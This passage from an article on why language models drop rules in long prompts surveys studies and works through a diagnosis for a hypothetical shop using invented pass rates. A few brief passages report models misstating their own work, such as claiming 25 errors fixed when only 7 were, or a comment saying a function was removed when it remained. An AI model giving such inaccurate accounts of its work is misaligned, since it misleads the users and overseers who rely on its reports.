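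However, Guo and colleagues changed the answers as well as the number of rules. They replaced the original answers with the best of several models' attempts, chosen by a vote. They also built the test, so its rules may resemble those in the expanded set more than those in the original.

Model size mattered little. Llama 3.3 70B passed 2.5 per cent of the prompts at the hardest level, while the smaller Llama, about one-ninth its size, passed 4.5 per cent after the expanded training. Failures caused by too little practice can therefore look like limits on a model's capacity. But both rates are very low, so training on long lists didn't solve the problem.

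Guo and colleagues published separate pass rates for rules that a program checked and rules that GPT-4o judged, but not for individual rules. At the hardest level, the expanded training raised the share of Llama's answers that kept every program-checked rule from 4 to 8 per cent, and the share that kept every judged rule from 42 to 52 per cent. The program-checked rules remained much more likely to fail. Some of that difference may come from lenient judging, which Harada and colleagues found with GPT-4o.

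Training on short lists of rules carries over only partly to real agents' prompts. Ren and colleagues trained eight models on their own prompts, which had one to five rules each, and IFEval scores rose by an average of 10.1 points. On the agent prompts collected by Qi and colleagues, the same training raised the per-rule pass rate by an average of 2.8 points, ranging from a loss of 0.3 to a gain of 6.1. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the IFEval score is the share of responses that follow every rule. The agent prompts also contained rules about using tools, which may need separate training.

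### Rules in the system prompt

A model's training examples may have put rules only in the user's message. To test this, Mu and colleagues compared results when the same IFEval rules were in the system prompt, with the task left in the user's message, and when they were at the start of the user's message. The table shows the all-rules pass rate in each position. The last two rows are versions of Llama 3 8B that Mu and colleagues fine-tuned.

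| Model | System prompt | User's message |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.1% | 84.3% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 72.8% | 83.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 86.0% | 86.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 87.9% | 92.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.6% | 77.9% |
| Llama 3 8B, simple system prompts in training | 50.9% | 53.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, realistic system prompts in training | 59.6% | 56.0% |

All the developers' own models did worse when the rules were in the system prompt, although the difference for Gemini 1.5 Pro was negligible. Mu and colleagues speculate that Google trained Gemini more on system prompts, but Google hasn't published the details.

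The last two rows are better evidence because the training is known. Both versions were trained on about the same number of examples. One mostly saw generic system prompts, such as instructions to give long, detailed answers, while the other saw many prompts from real chatbots. The realistic examples raised the pass rate by 8.7 points when the rules were in the system prompt, but by only 2.6 points when the same rules were in the user's message. So following a system prompt depends partly on training with system prompts.

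These models are old, and the problem may be smaller now. Eliav moved rules between the two positions in newer models and found no consistent effect.

Realistic examples weren't always enough, either. Mu and colleagues gave the same training to a version of Llama 3.1 8B that Meta had already taught to follow instructions. Its pass rate for rules in the system prompt fell slightly, from 66 to 64 per cent. They also tested whether it would follow its system prompt after seeing 5 to 20 examples of an unrelated task, such as translation. Its pass rate on that test fell from 62 to 29 per cent.

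Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers to the same prompt, produced much larger gains. On its own, it raised the two rates to 77 and 83 per cent. Some of the worse answers broke the system prompt or followed a different one, so training on examples of broken rules may matter as much as training on realistic prompts.

Mu and colleagues also ran a stress test with longer lists. They added 1 to 20 rules to the system prompt of a text adventure game. Each rule required particular text under a particular condition. Preset messages triggered the rules one at a time, and a run passed only if the model followed them all. As the list grew, the pass rate approached zero for all five models tested: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o3-mini, DeepSeek V3 and DeepSeek R1.

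That collapse doesn't necessarily mean the lists went beyond what the models were trained on. Even if the models followed each rule as reliably as before, they would pass fewer runs as the list grew. Longer lists also meant longer conversations, because each rule needed its own message. The test didn't include the models that Mu and colleagues had trained, so it can't show whether better training would have delayed the collapse.

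### Short examples and long conversations

A model trained on short examples might follow the system prompt less reliably when the user's message is long. In *System-Prompt Anchoring with Cross-Attention Layers*, Li (2026) put IFEval tasks and their rules in the system prompt and filled the user's message with unrelated essays, for a total of about 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. The message ended with a request to do the task in the system prompt. Llama 3.1 8B passed 71 per cent of the ordinary IFEval prompts but 41 per cent of the long ones.

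Li also trained three modified versions of the model on 50,000 examples, none longer than 2,048 tokens. One had adjustments throughout the network, another had extra feed-forward layers, and the third had extra attention layers that could attend only to the system prompt.

| Version | Ordinary prompts | Long prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.2% | 41.4% |
| Adjustments throughout | 57.1% | 34.7% |
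| Extra feed-forward layers | 61.7% | 31.8% |
| Extra attention to the system prompt | 69.1% | 33.9% |

If short examples had damaged only the handling of long prompts, scores on long prompts (last column) should have fallen more than scores on ordinary ones (middle column). That clearly happened in the version with extra attention, which lost 2 points on ordinary prompts and 7.5 on long ones. But the version with adjustments throughout lost 14 points on ordinary prompts and 6.7 on long ones, and the feed-forward version lost between 9 and 10 on both. Each version was trained only once, so these results don't settle the question.

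The version with extra attention still lost half its score on the long prompts, even though the user's essays couldn't take any attention away from the system prompt in its added layers. Attending to the rules may not help much if the model was never trained to follow them after 30,000 tokens of other text. However, the original layers were still open to attention dilution, and they did most of the processing.

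### Scorers that miss broken rules

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to follow a long list of rules only if the scorer detects when the model breaks one. *COMPLIBENCH* (Yang, Yao et al., 2026) tested this with 318 artificial customer-service conversations for airlines, healthcare and insurance. The conversations averaged 16.6 turns, of which 3.7 broke a rule in the company's guidelines.

Yang and colleagues gave these conversations to nine reward models, which developers can use to score replies, and had them judge whether each reply followed the guidelines. The best accuracy was about 60 per cent on replies that followed them and 50 per cent on replies that didn't, which is hardly better than guessing. Yang and colleagues think this is probably because developers trained these models to compare answers to single messages.

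If the gap does explain the drops, it may sustain itself. A developer could train a model on long rule lists and still teach it little, because the scorer would reward many answers that broke the rules. A program can reliably check some rules, but not most of the rules in a customer-service manual.

Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on 1,400 airline examples raised the share of breaches it caught from 26 to 89 per cent in the healthcare conversations and from 32 to 87 per cent in the insurance ones. It also became more accurate on replies that followed the rules, so it wasn't simply reporting more breaches.

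Fine-tuning didn't change the model's size, so its earlier failures can't have come from a fixed limit on capacity. But the training and test conversations came from the same generator, so the improvement may be less general than it looks. Recognising a broken rule is also a different task from following a rule while writing.

### Number of rules or kind of rule?

Keyword lists are strong evidence that models don't start dropping rules simply because a prompt contains more of them than the training prompts did. In Arize's rerun of IFScale, GPT-5.5 included about 99 per cent of 5,000 required words. OpenAI hasn't published the training prompts, but they are unlikely to have contained many lists of that length. The model must have learned something about including words that also works on much longer lists.

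In Vasileva's results with mixed rules, the average per-rule pass rate fell steadily from the second rule to the twelfth, again with no sudden change after five or six rules, where open training recipes usually stop. But the 15 models may have had different training limits, and averaging their results could hide a sharper drop in each one.

A gap in the *kinds* of rule is more promising, because it could explain why a model drops one rule and keeps the one next to it. Pyatkin and colleagues found that many models do well on IFEval's 25 types of rule but poorly on the 58 new types in IFBench. The open model Tülu 3 8B scored 82.4 per cent on IFEval and 28.9 per cent on IFBench. Reinforcement learning with 29 further types of rule, none in IFBench, raised these scores to 92.2 and 45.9 per cent. The new types may also be harder, but the improvement shows that lack of training was part of the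 problem.

The numbers inside a rule can matter too. For instance, Pyatkin and colleagues trained one model to keep to limits of 20 to 40 sentences, then tested it with limits of 1 to 20. Across such rules, models trained on a different range from the test consistently did worse than models trained on the same range. Training on a wider range that included the test values worked as well as training on the test range, and often better. Because the type of rule stayed the same, this is one of the clearest demonstrations that mismatch itself causes failures.

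Rufus-Air and GLM-4.5-Air have the same size, architecture and base model but different training recipes. Rufus-Air scored 76.9 per cent on IFBench and GLM-4.5-Air 33.6. Differences in training can therefore more than double a model's compliance with unfamiliar rules, even when each prompt contains only one or two.

However, training models more on following rules can make their answers worse. Pyatkin and colleagues found that their trained models tended to prioritize the rule over the task. Asked for a tiramisu recipe that never repeats a word, such a model is more likely to avoid repetition even if that makes the recipe worse. One model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general answer quality, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. A developer may therefore have good reasons not to train for rule-following alone.

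None of these studies varied only the length of the training prompts and then measured which rules failed. Qi and colleagues say that few people have explored training on long instructions because such data is scarce, and they suggest product manuals as a source. A researcher could train one copy of a model on 12,000 prompts with five rules each and another on 3,000 prompts with twenty, so that both copies practise the same 60,000 rules. If the second copy did better only on long lists, length would be responsible, and the pass rate for each rule would show which rules benefited.

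### Conditional rules and the missing order number

A training gap is less likely to explain why Pellwick's model dropped the bullet-point rule than why it dropped the other rule. Formatting rules are common in training. Before any extra training, Pyatkin and colleagues' starting model scored 94 per cent on IFEval's formatting rules, compared with 69 per cent on its length rules. Leaving formatting rules out of the extra training barely changed the model's overall score. But IFEval's formatting rules mostly require a format, and a model may need different training to follow a ban on one.

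Rule 4, on the order number, is conditional. Qi and colleagues found conditional rules in about 43 per cent of real applications, but say that research on instruction following usually overlooks them. All 15 models they tested did worse on conditional rules than on plain ones. GPT-4o, for instance, followed 35 per cent of conditional rules and 58 per cent of plain ones.

To find out why, Qi and colleagues took conditional rules that four of the models had broken and removed the condition, so that the rule always applied. In more than 30 per cent of cases, the model then followed the rule, so it could do what the rule required but had failed to recognise that the condition was met. In most of the other cases, the model still broke the rule, so better practice with conditions would probably not have been enough.

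## Diagnosing one dropped rule, step by step

Suppose Pellwick wants to know why its model breaks rule 2, "Write in ordinary paragraphs. Do not use bullet points." For comparison, the shop adds a ninth rule, "Include the ticket number", and its software puts a ticket number at the top of every customer's message. Pellwick's pass rates below are invented.

The shop collects 450 different messages in which customers ask how to do something, such as return a kettle or descale a coffee machine. The ban on bullets matters most in these cases, because the model has steps to set out. A program marks a reply as a failure if any line begins with a hyphen, an asterisk or a number, so numbered lists count as bullets.

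Every test uses the same messages, because the task can affect compliance more than the prompt does. In McMillan's coding study, agents included the required comment in 71 per cent of functions when they built an analytics dashboard but only 45 per cent when they reorganised a sidebar. That difference was larger than any produced by changing the instruction file.

### The tests in order

Pellwick first checks the saved text of each request and finds rule 2 in all of them. Its staff then try to write each message a reply that keeps every rule. They can't do this for 20 messages, because the steps don't fit into 80 words. The shop excludes those messages, which leaves 430.

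No other rule clashes with the ban. If one did, the shop should replace it with a neutral line, because deleting it would also shorten the prompt. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, used filler lines this way to change the number of conflicts in a message without changing its length. They also tested each instruction alone as a control.

The shop then runs the remaining tests:

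| Prompt | Replies without bullets | Replies with the ticket number |
|---|---|---|
| All nine rules, with the tested rule replaced by a neutral sentence | 30% | 2% |
| All nine rules | 69% | 97% |
| The tested rule alone | 85% | 99% |
| The tested rule and eight unrelated rules | 70% | 97% |
| The tested rule and eight neutral sentences | 85% | 99% |
| The tested rule and 3,000 words of earlier conversation | 83% | 99% |
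| The bullet rule reversed, alone | 99% follow it | – |
| The bullet rule reworded, alone | 87% | – |

Bullets appear in 31 of 100 replies when the prompt contains all nine rules, and in 15 of 100 when the ban on bullets is the only rule. An operator who skipped the second test would blame the long list for all 31 failures, although about half as many happen without it.

The eight unrelated rules cover things like spelling and date formats, and none affects layout. They lower the pass rate to 70 per cent, almost the same as in the real prompt, so Pellwick's particular choice of rules doesn't seem to be the problem. Eight neutral sentences of the same length, such as "The warehouse is in Leeds", have no effect, so the drop comes from the extra rules rather than the extra text.

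A long conversation makes little difference either, and a gap of 2 points could easily be chance. The added conversation should contain no bullets and no steps written out in prose, since the model might copy the style of its own earlier replies.

To reverse the rule, the shop changes it to "Write any steps as bullet points." The subject and the checking program stay the same, but the rule now matches the model's habit, and nearly all the failures disappear. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, real models nearly always included an exact number of bullet points when that was the only rule, but failed more often when there were others. So matching a habit doesn't fully protect a rule, although that rule was harder because it also required counting the bullets.

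Finally, the shop changes the wording to "Write any steps in sentences." The result is too close to the original to show a difference. But a single rewording is weak evidence, so the shop should try several versions before it decides that wording doesn't matter. Zhan and colleagues found that two sentences that began with "Avoid" and stated the same requirement had very different effects.

### What each explanation predicts

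The table shows what should happen to the bullet ban if one explanation were the whole cause.

| Test | Capacity | Default conflict | Wording | Training mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the rule alone | Failures nearly vanish | Failures remain | Failures remain | Failures nearly vanish |
| Add unrelated rules | More failures | Little change | Little change | More failures once the list is longer than those in training |
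| Add text without rules | More failures, if distance matters | Little change | Little change | More failures, if training prompts were short |
| Reverse the rule | Little change | Failures nearly vanish | Little change, if the sentence has the same form | Little change, unless training covered one version more than the other |
| Reword the rule | Little change | Little change | Fewer failures | Fewer failures, if the new wording is more common in training |

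Checking the context and removing clashes don't appear in the table, because those steps look for causes outside the four explanations.

No single column fits Pellwick's results. Some failures remain when the rule is given alone but disappear when it is reversed, which suggests that the rule conflicts with the model's habits. The additional failures when the shop adds other rules suggest a problem with capacity or training. Nothing so far suggests that distance or wording is a cause.

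Adding eight rules lowered compliance with the ban by 15 percentage points and with the ticket-number rule by only 2. This difference is weak evidence that load is especially bad for prohibitions, because the ticket rule was much easier to begin with. Its breaches tripled, from 1 to 3 in every 100 replies, while breaches of the ban only doubled. The reversed bullet rule is a fairer comparison because it concerns the same part of the reply as the ban.

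### Replacing the rule with a placeholder

The first row of Pellwick's results uses a method from Zhu (2026), in *Dead Text or Binding Clause?*, for measuring whether a clause in a prompt changes what the model does. Zhu replaces the clause with a neutral placeholder of the same length in the same position, then compares the results:

adherence = pass rate with the clause

effect = adherence − pass rate with the placeholder

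For rule 2, the placeholder could be "Pellwick Home first opened its doors in spring 1998", which also has nine words. Deleting the rule instead would shorten the prompt and move all the later text. When Zhu tried both methods on ten clauses, the methods agreed on only six, which was no better than chance.

Each clause falls into one of five states, depending on the two measurements. Adherence of 80 per cent or more counts as high, and an effect within 20 points of zero counts as no effect. The examples are invented.

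| State | Adherence | Effect | Example: pass rate with the rule and with the placeholder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted | High | Positive | Include the ticket number: 97%, 2% |
| Redundant | High | None | Do not mention other shops: 99%, 98% |
| Underpowered | Low | Positive | Do not use bullet points: 69%, 30% |
| Inert | Low | None | Keep every reply under 80 words: 41%, 38% |
| Adverse | Any | Negative | Do not mention delivery delays: 60%, 85% |

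A pass rate alone would make the first two rules look equally successful, even though the model would rarely mention other shops even without being told not to. It would also hide the difference between the bullet ban, which prevents many bulleted replies, and the word limit, which has almost no effect. In the last row, naming the forbidden subject seems to make the model bring it up.

The bullet ban is underpowered. The placeholder test shows that the rule still affects the model, so the model can't have lost it entirely, but its influence is too weak. The cause could be a strong habit, a long list of rules or weak wording.

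Zhu's version collects pairs of replies, one with the clause and one with the placeholder, until both classifications reach 80 per cent confidence. If they haven't reached it after 30 pairs, it leaves the clause unclassified. In simulations of the hardest cases, the method chose the right state 71 per cent of the time.

Such small samples can detect only large effects. Zhu also tested 60 administrative sentences unrelated to the task, with ten pairs each, and some appeared to change the pass rate by up to 30 points. An operator looking for a 15-point effect of load needs far more replies. The thresholds may not suit a customer-service model, because Zhu designed the method to find requirements that a model keeps following after the user has withdrawn them, and tested it mainly on Qwen3-8B writing Python.

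### Crossing load, habit and wording

Changing one thing at a time can't show whether two causes make each other worse. To find out, the shop writes four versions of the rule and tests each one alone and with the eight unrelated rules. Two versions oppose the model's habit and two agree with it. In each pair, one is a request and the other a prohibition.

| Rule | Agrees with the habit? | Alone | With eight unrelated rules |
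|---|---|---|---|
| Write any steps in sentences. | No | 87% | 72% |
| Do not write any steps as bullet points. | No | 83% | 68% |
| Write any steps as bullet points. | Yes | 99% | 98% |
| Do not write any steps in sentences. | Yes | 97% | 94% |

An *interaction* is the part of a result that the separate effects don't explain. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) calculates it by subtraction:

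interaction = actual result − (baseline + sum of the separate effects)

To apply this to load and habit, the shop first averages the two wordings. In the baseline case, the rule stands alone and agrees with the habit, and the model keeps it 98 per cent of the time. Adding eight rules lowers that rate by 2 points, and opposing the habit lowers it by 13. If the effects added up, the model would keep a rule with both disadvantages 83 per cent of the time. The actual figure is 70 per cent, so the interaction is −13 points.

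Load raised the number of breaches from 15 to 30 in every 100 replies for the rule that opposes a habit, and from 2 to 4 for the other rule. The first increase is much larger in percentage points, but breaches doubled in both cases. The results therefore also fit a simpler account, in which load doubles the failure rate of any rule and habit determines what that rate was before load was added.

Wording makes a small difference in this example. The request does 2 to 4 points better than the prohibition in every condition, and load affects the two wordings almost equally. The shop should check each pair of causes separately, because a single subtraction with all three would mix the interaction between load and habit with the other interactions.

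### How many messages the tests need

Small changes in a high pass rate take many replies to detect. Bhandari, Petrisor and Schemitsch (2007), in *Outcome measurements in orthopedic*, work through an example in which 5 per cent of ankle patients need a second operation after one treatment and 10 per cent after another. The calculation is the same for a rule whose pass rate falls from 95 to 90 per cent:

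n = (1.96 × √(2 × 0.075 × 0.925) + 0.84 × √(0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90))² ÷ 0.05² ≈ 430

Here n is the number of independent replies in each condition. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives the experiment an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of this size, known as its *power*. The fall from 85 to 70 per cent in Pellwick's tests is much larger, so about 120 replies per condition would be enough.

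Estimating an interaction usually takes a larger sample than estimating a main effect, which is the average effect of one factor. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) explains that, in a balanced experiment, the interaction estimate has twice the standard error. An interaction half the size of the main effect therefore needs 16 times the sample, one of equal size needs 4 times, and one twice as large needs the same sample. In Pellwick's case, load causes an average drop of 8.5 points and the interaction is 13 points, so the shop needs about 1.7 times the sample.

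An experiment that is too small can also produce false precision. An experiment with 80 per cent power for the main effect has only 10 per cent power for an interaction half as large. The interaction estimates that reach statistical significance are then, on average, more than three times the true value.

The shop can't reach 430 independent replies by sending 43 messages ten times each. Some messages nearly always lead to bullets and others almost never do, so a repeated message mostly produces the same result again. The usual correction is:

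effective number of replies = total replies ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of replies per message, and ρ measures how similar those replies are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. *Who Gets Named* (2026), which studied when models name individual people, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. Its ρ was about 0.26, so its 2,400 answers were worth about 407 independent ones.

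With the same ρ, Pellwick's 430 replies to 43 messages would be worth about 130 independent replies. Sending the same messages more times could not raise that above about 167.

Repeated verdicts from a judge model may add even less. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) tested 42 combinations of model, prompt and data. However many times a model rated the same item, its ratings were worth at most about three independent ones, and sometimes barely more than one.

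Reusing the same 430 messages in every condition usually makes the comparison more precise. The shop can check whether each message's result changes when it adds the eight rules, so differences between easy and hard messages largely cancel out. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a free software library for such comparisons. If the shop sends messages more than once in the same condition, the library can resample whole messages instead of single replies, so that repeats don't make the result look more certain than it is.

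### Why the model's own account isn't enough

Asking the model why it used bullets would be much quicker, but even a plausible answer is poor evidence of the cause. The answer might be that a list seemed clearer, or that the model had overlooked the rule.

In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six leading models explained their mistakes after misjudging the age of a text's author. The model that described its bias most fluently was also the most affected by it.

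Models can be wrong about whether they followed an instruction. One program in Zhu's experiments still contained a function the user had told the model to remove, next to a comment saying it had been removed. *Logical AI OS* (2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model that received a list of its errors and reported 25 of them as fixed, but only 7 passed a second check.

The working that a reasoning model writes before its answer is more useful because it can show that the model noticed the rule, though not why the rule failed. In an example from *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026), a model wrote in its working that its reply must not contain a secret access code, then included the code anyway. If Pellwick's model wrote "no bullet points" in its working and still used them, the shop could rule out simple forgetting, but not habit, load or wording.

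### The explanation that outsiders can't test

Pellwick can change its prompt but not the model's training, so it can't test the training-mismatch explanation. The extra failures that appear with eight more rules could come from limited capacity or from too little training on long lists.

Finding the number of rules at which failures begin also wouldn't show whether the cause is a mismatch with the training data or a limit on the model's capacity. According to Kutomanov, *RECAST* started from the observation that models stop coping with more than ten explicit requirements, and that existing training sets contained no more than ten per example. This fits the mismatch explanation, but an operator would see the same failures if ten were the limit of the model's capacity.

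The shop could train an open model on longer lists, as *RECAST* did. If the open model then obeyed the bullet ban more often, that would show that practice can help, but not that a lack of practice caused the failures in the model that answers Pellwick's customers. Only the laboratory that trained the customer-facing model can retrain it on longer lists and repeat the test.
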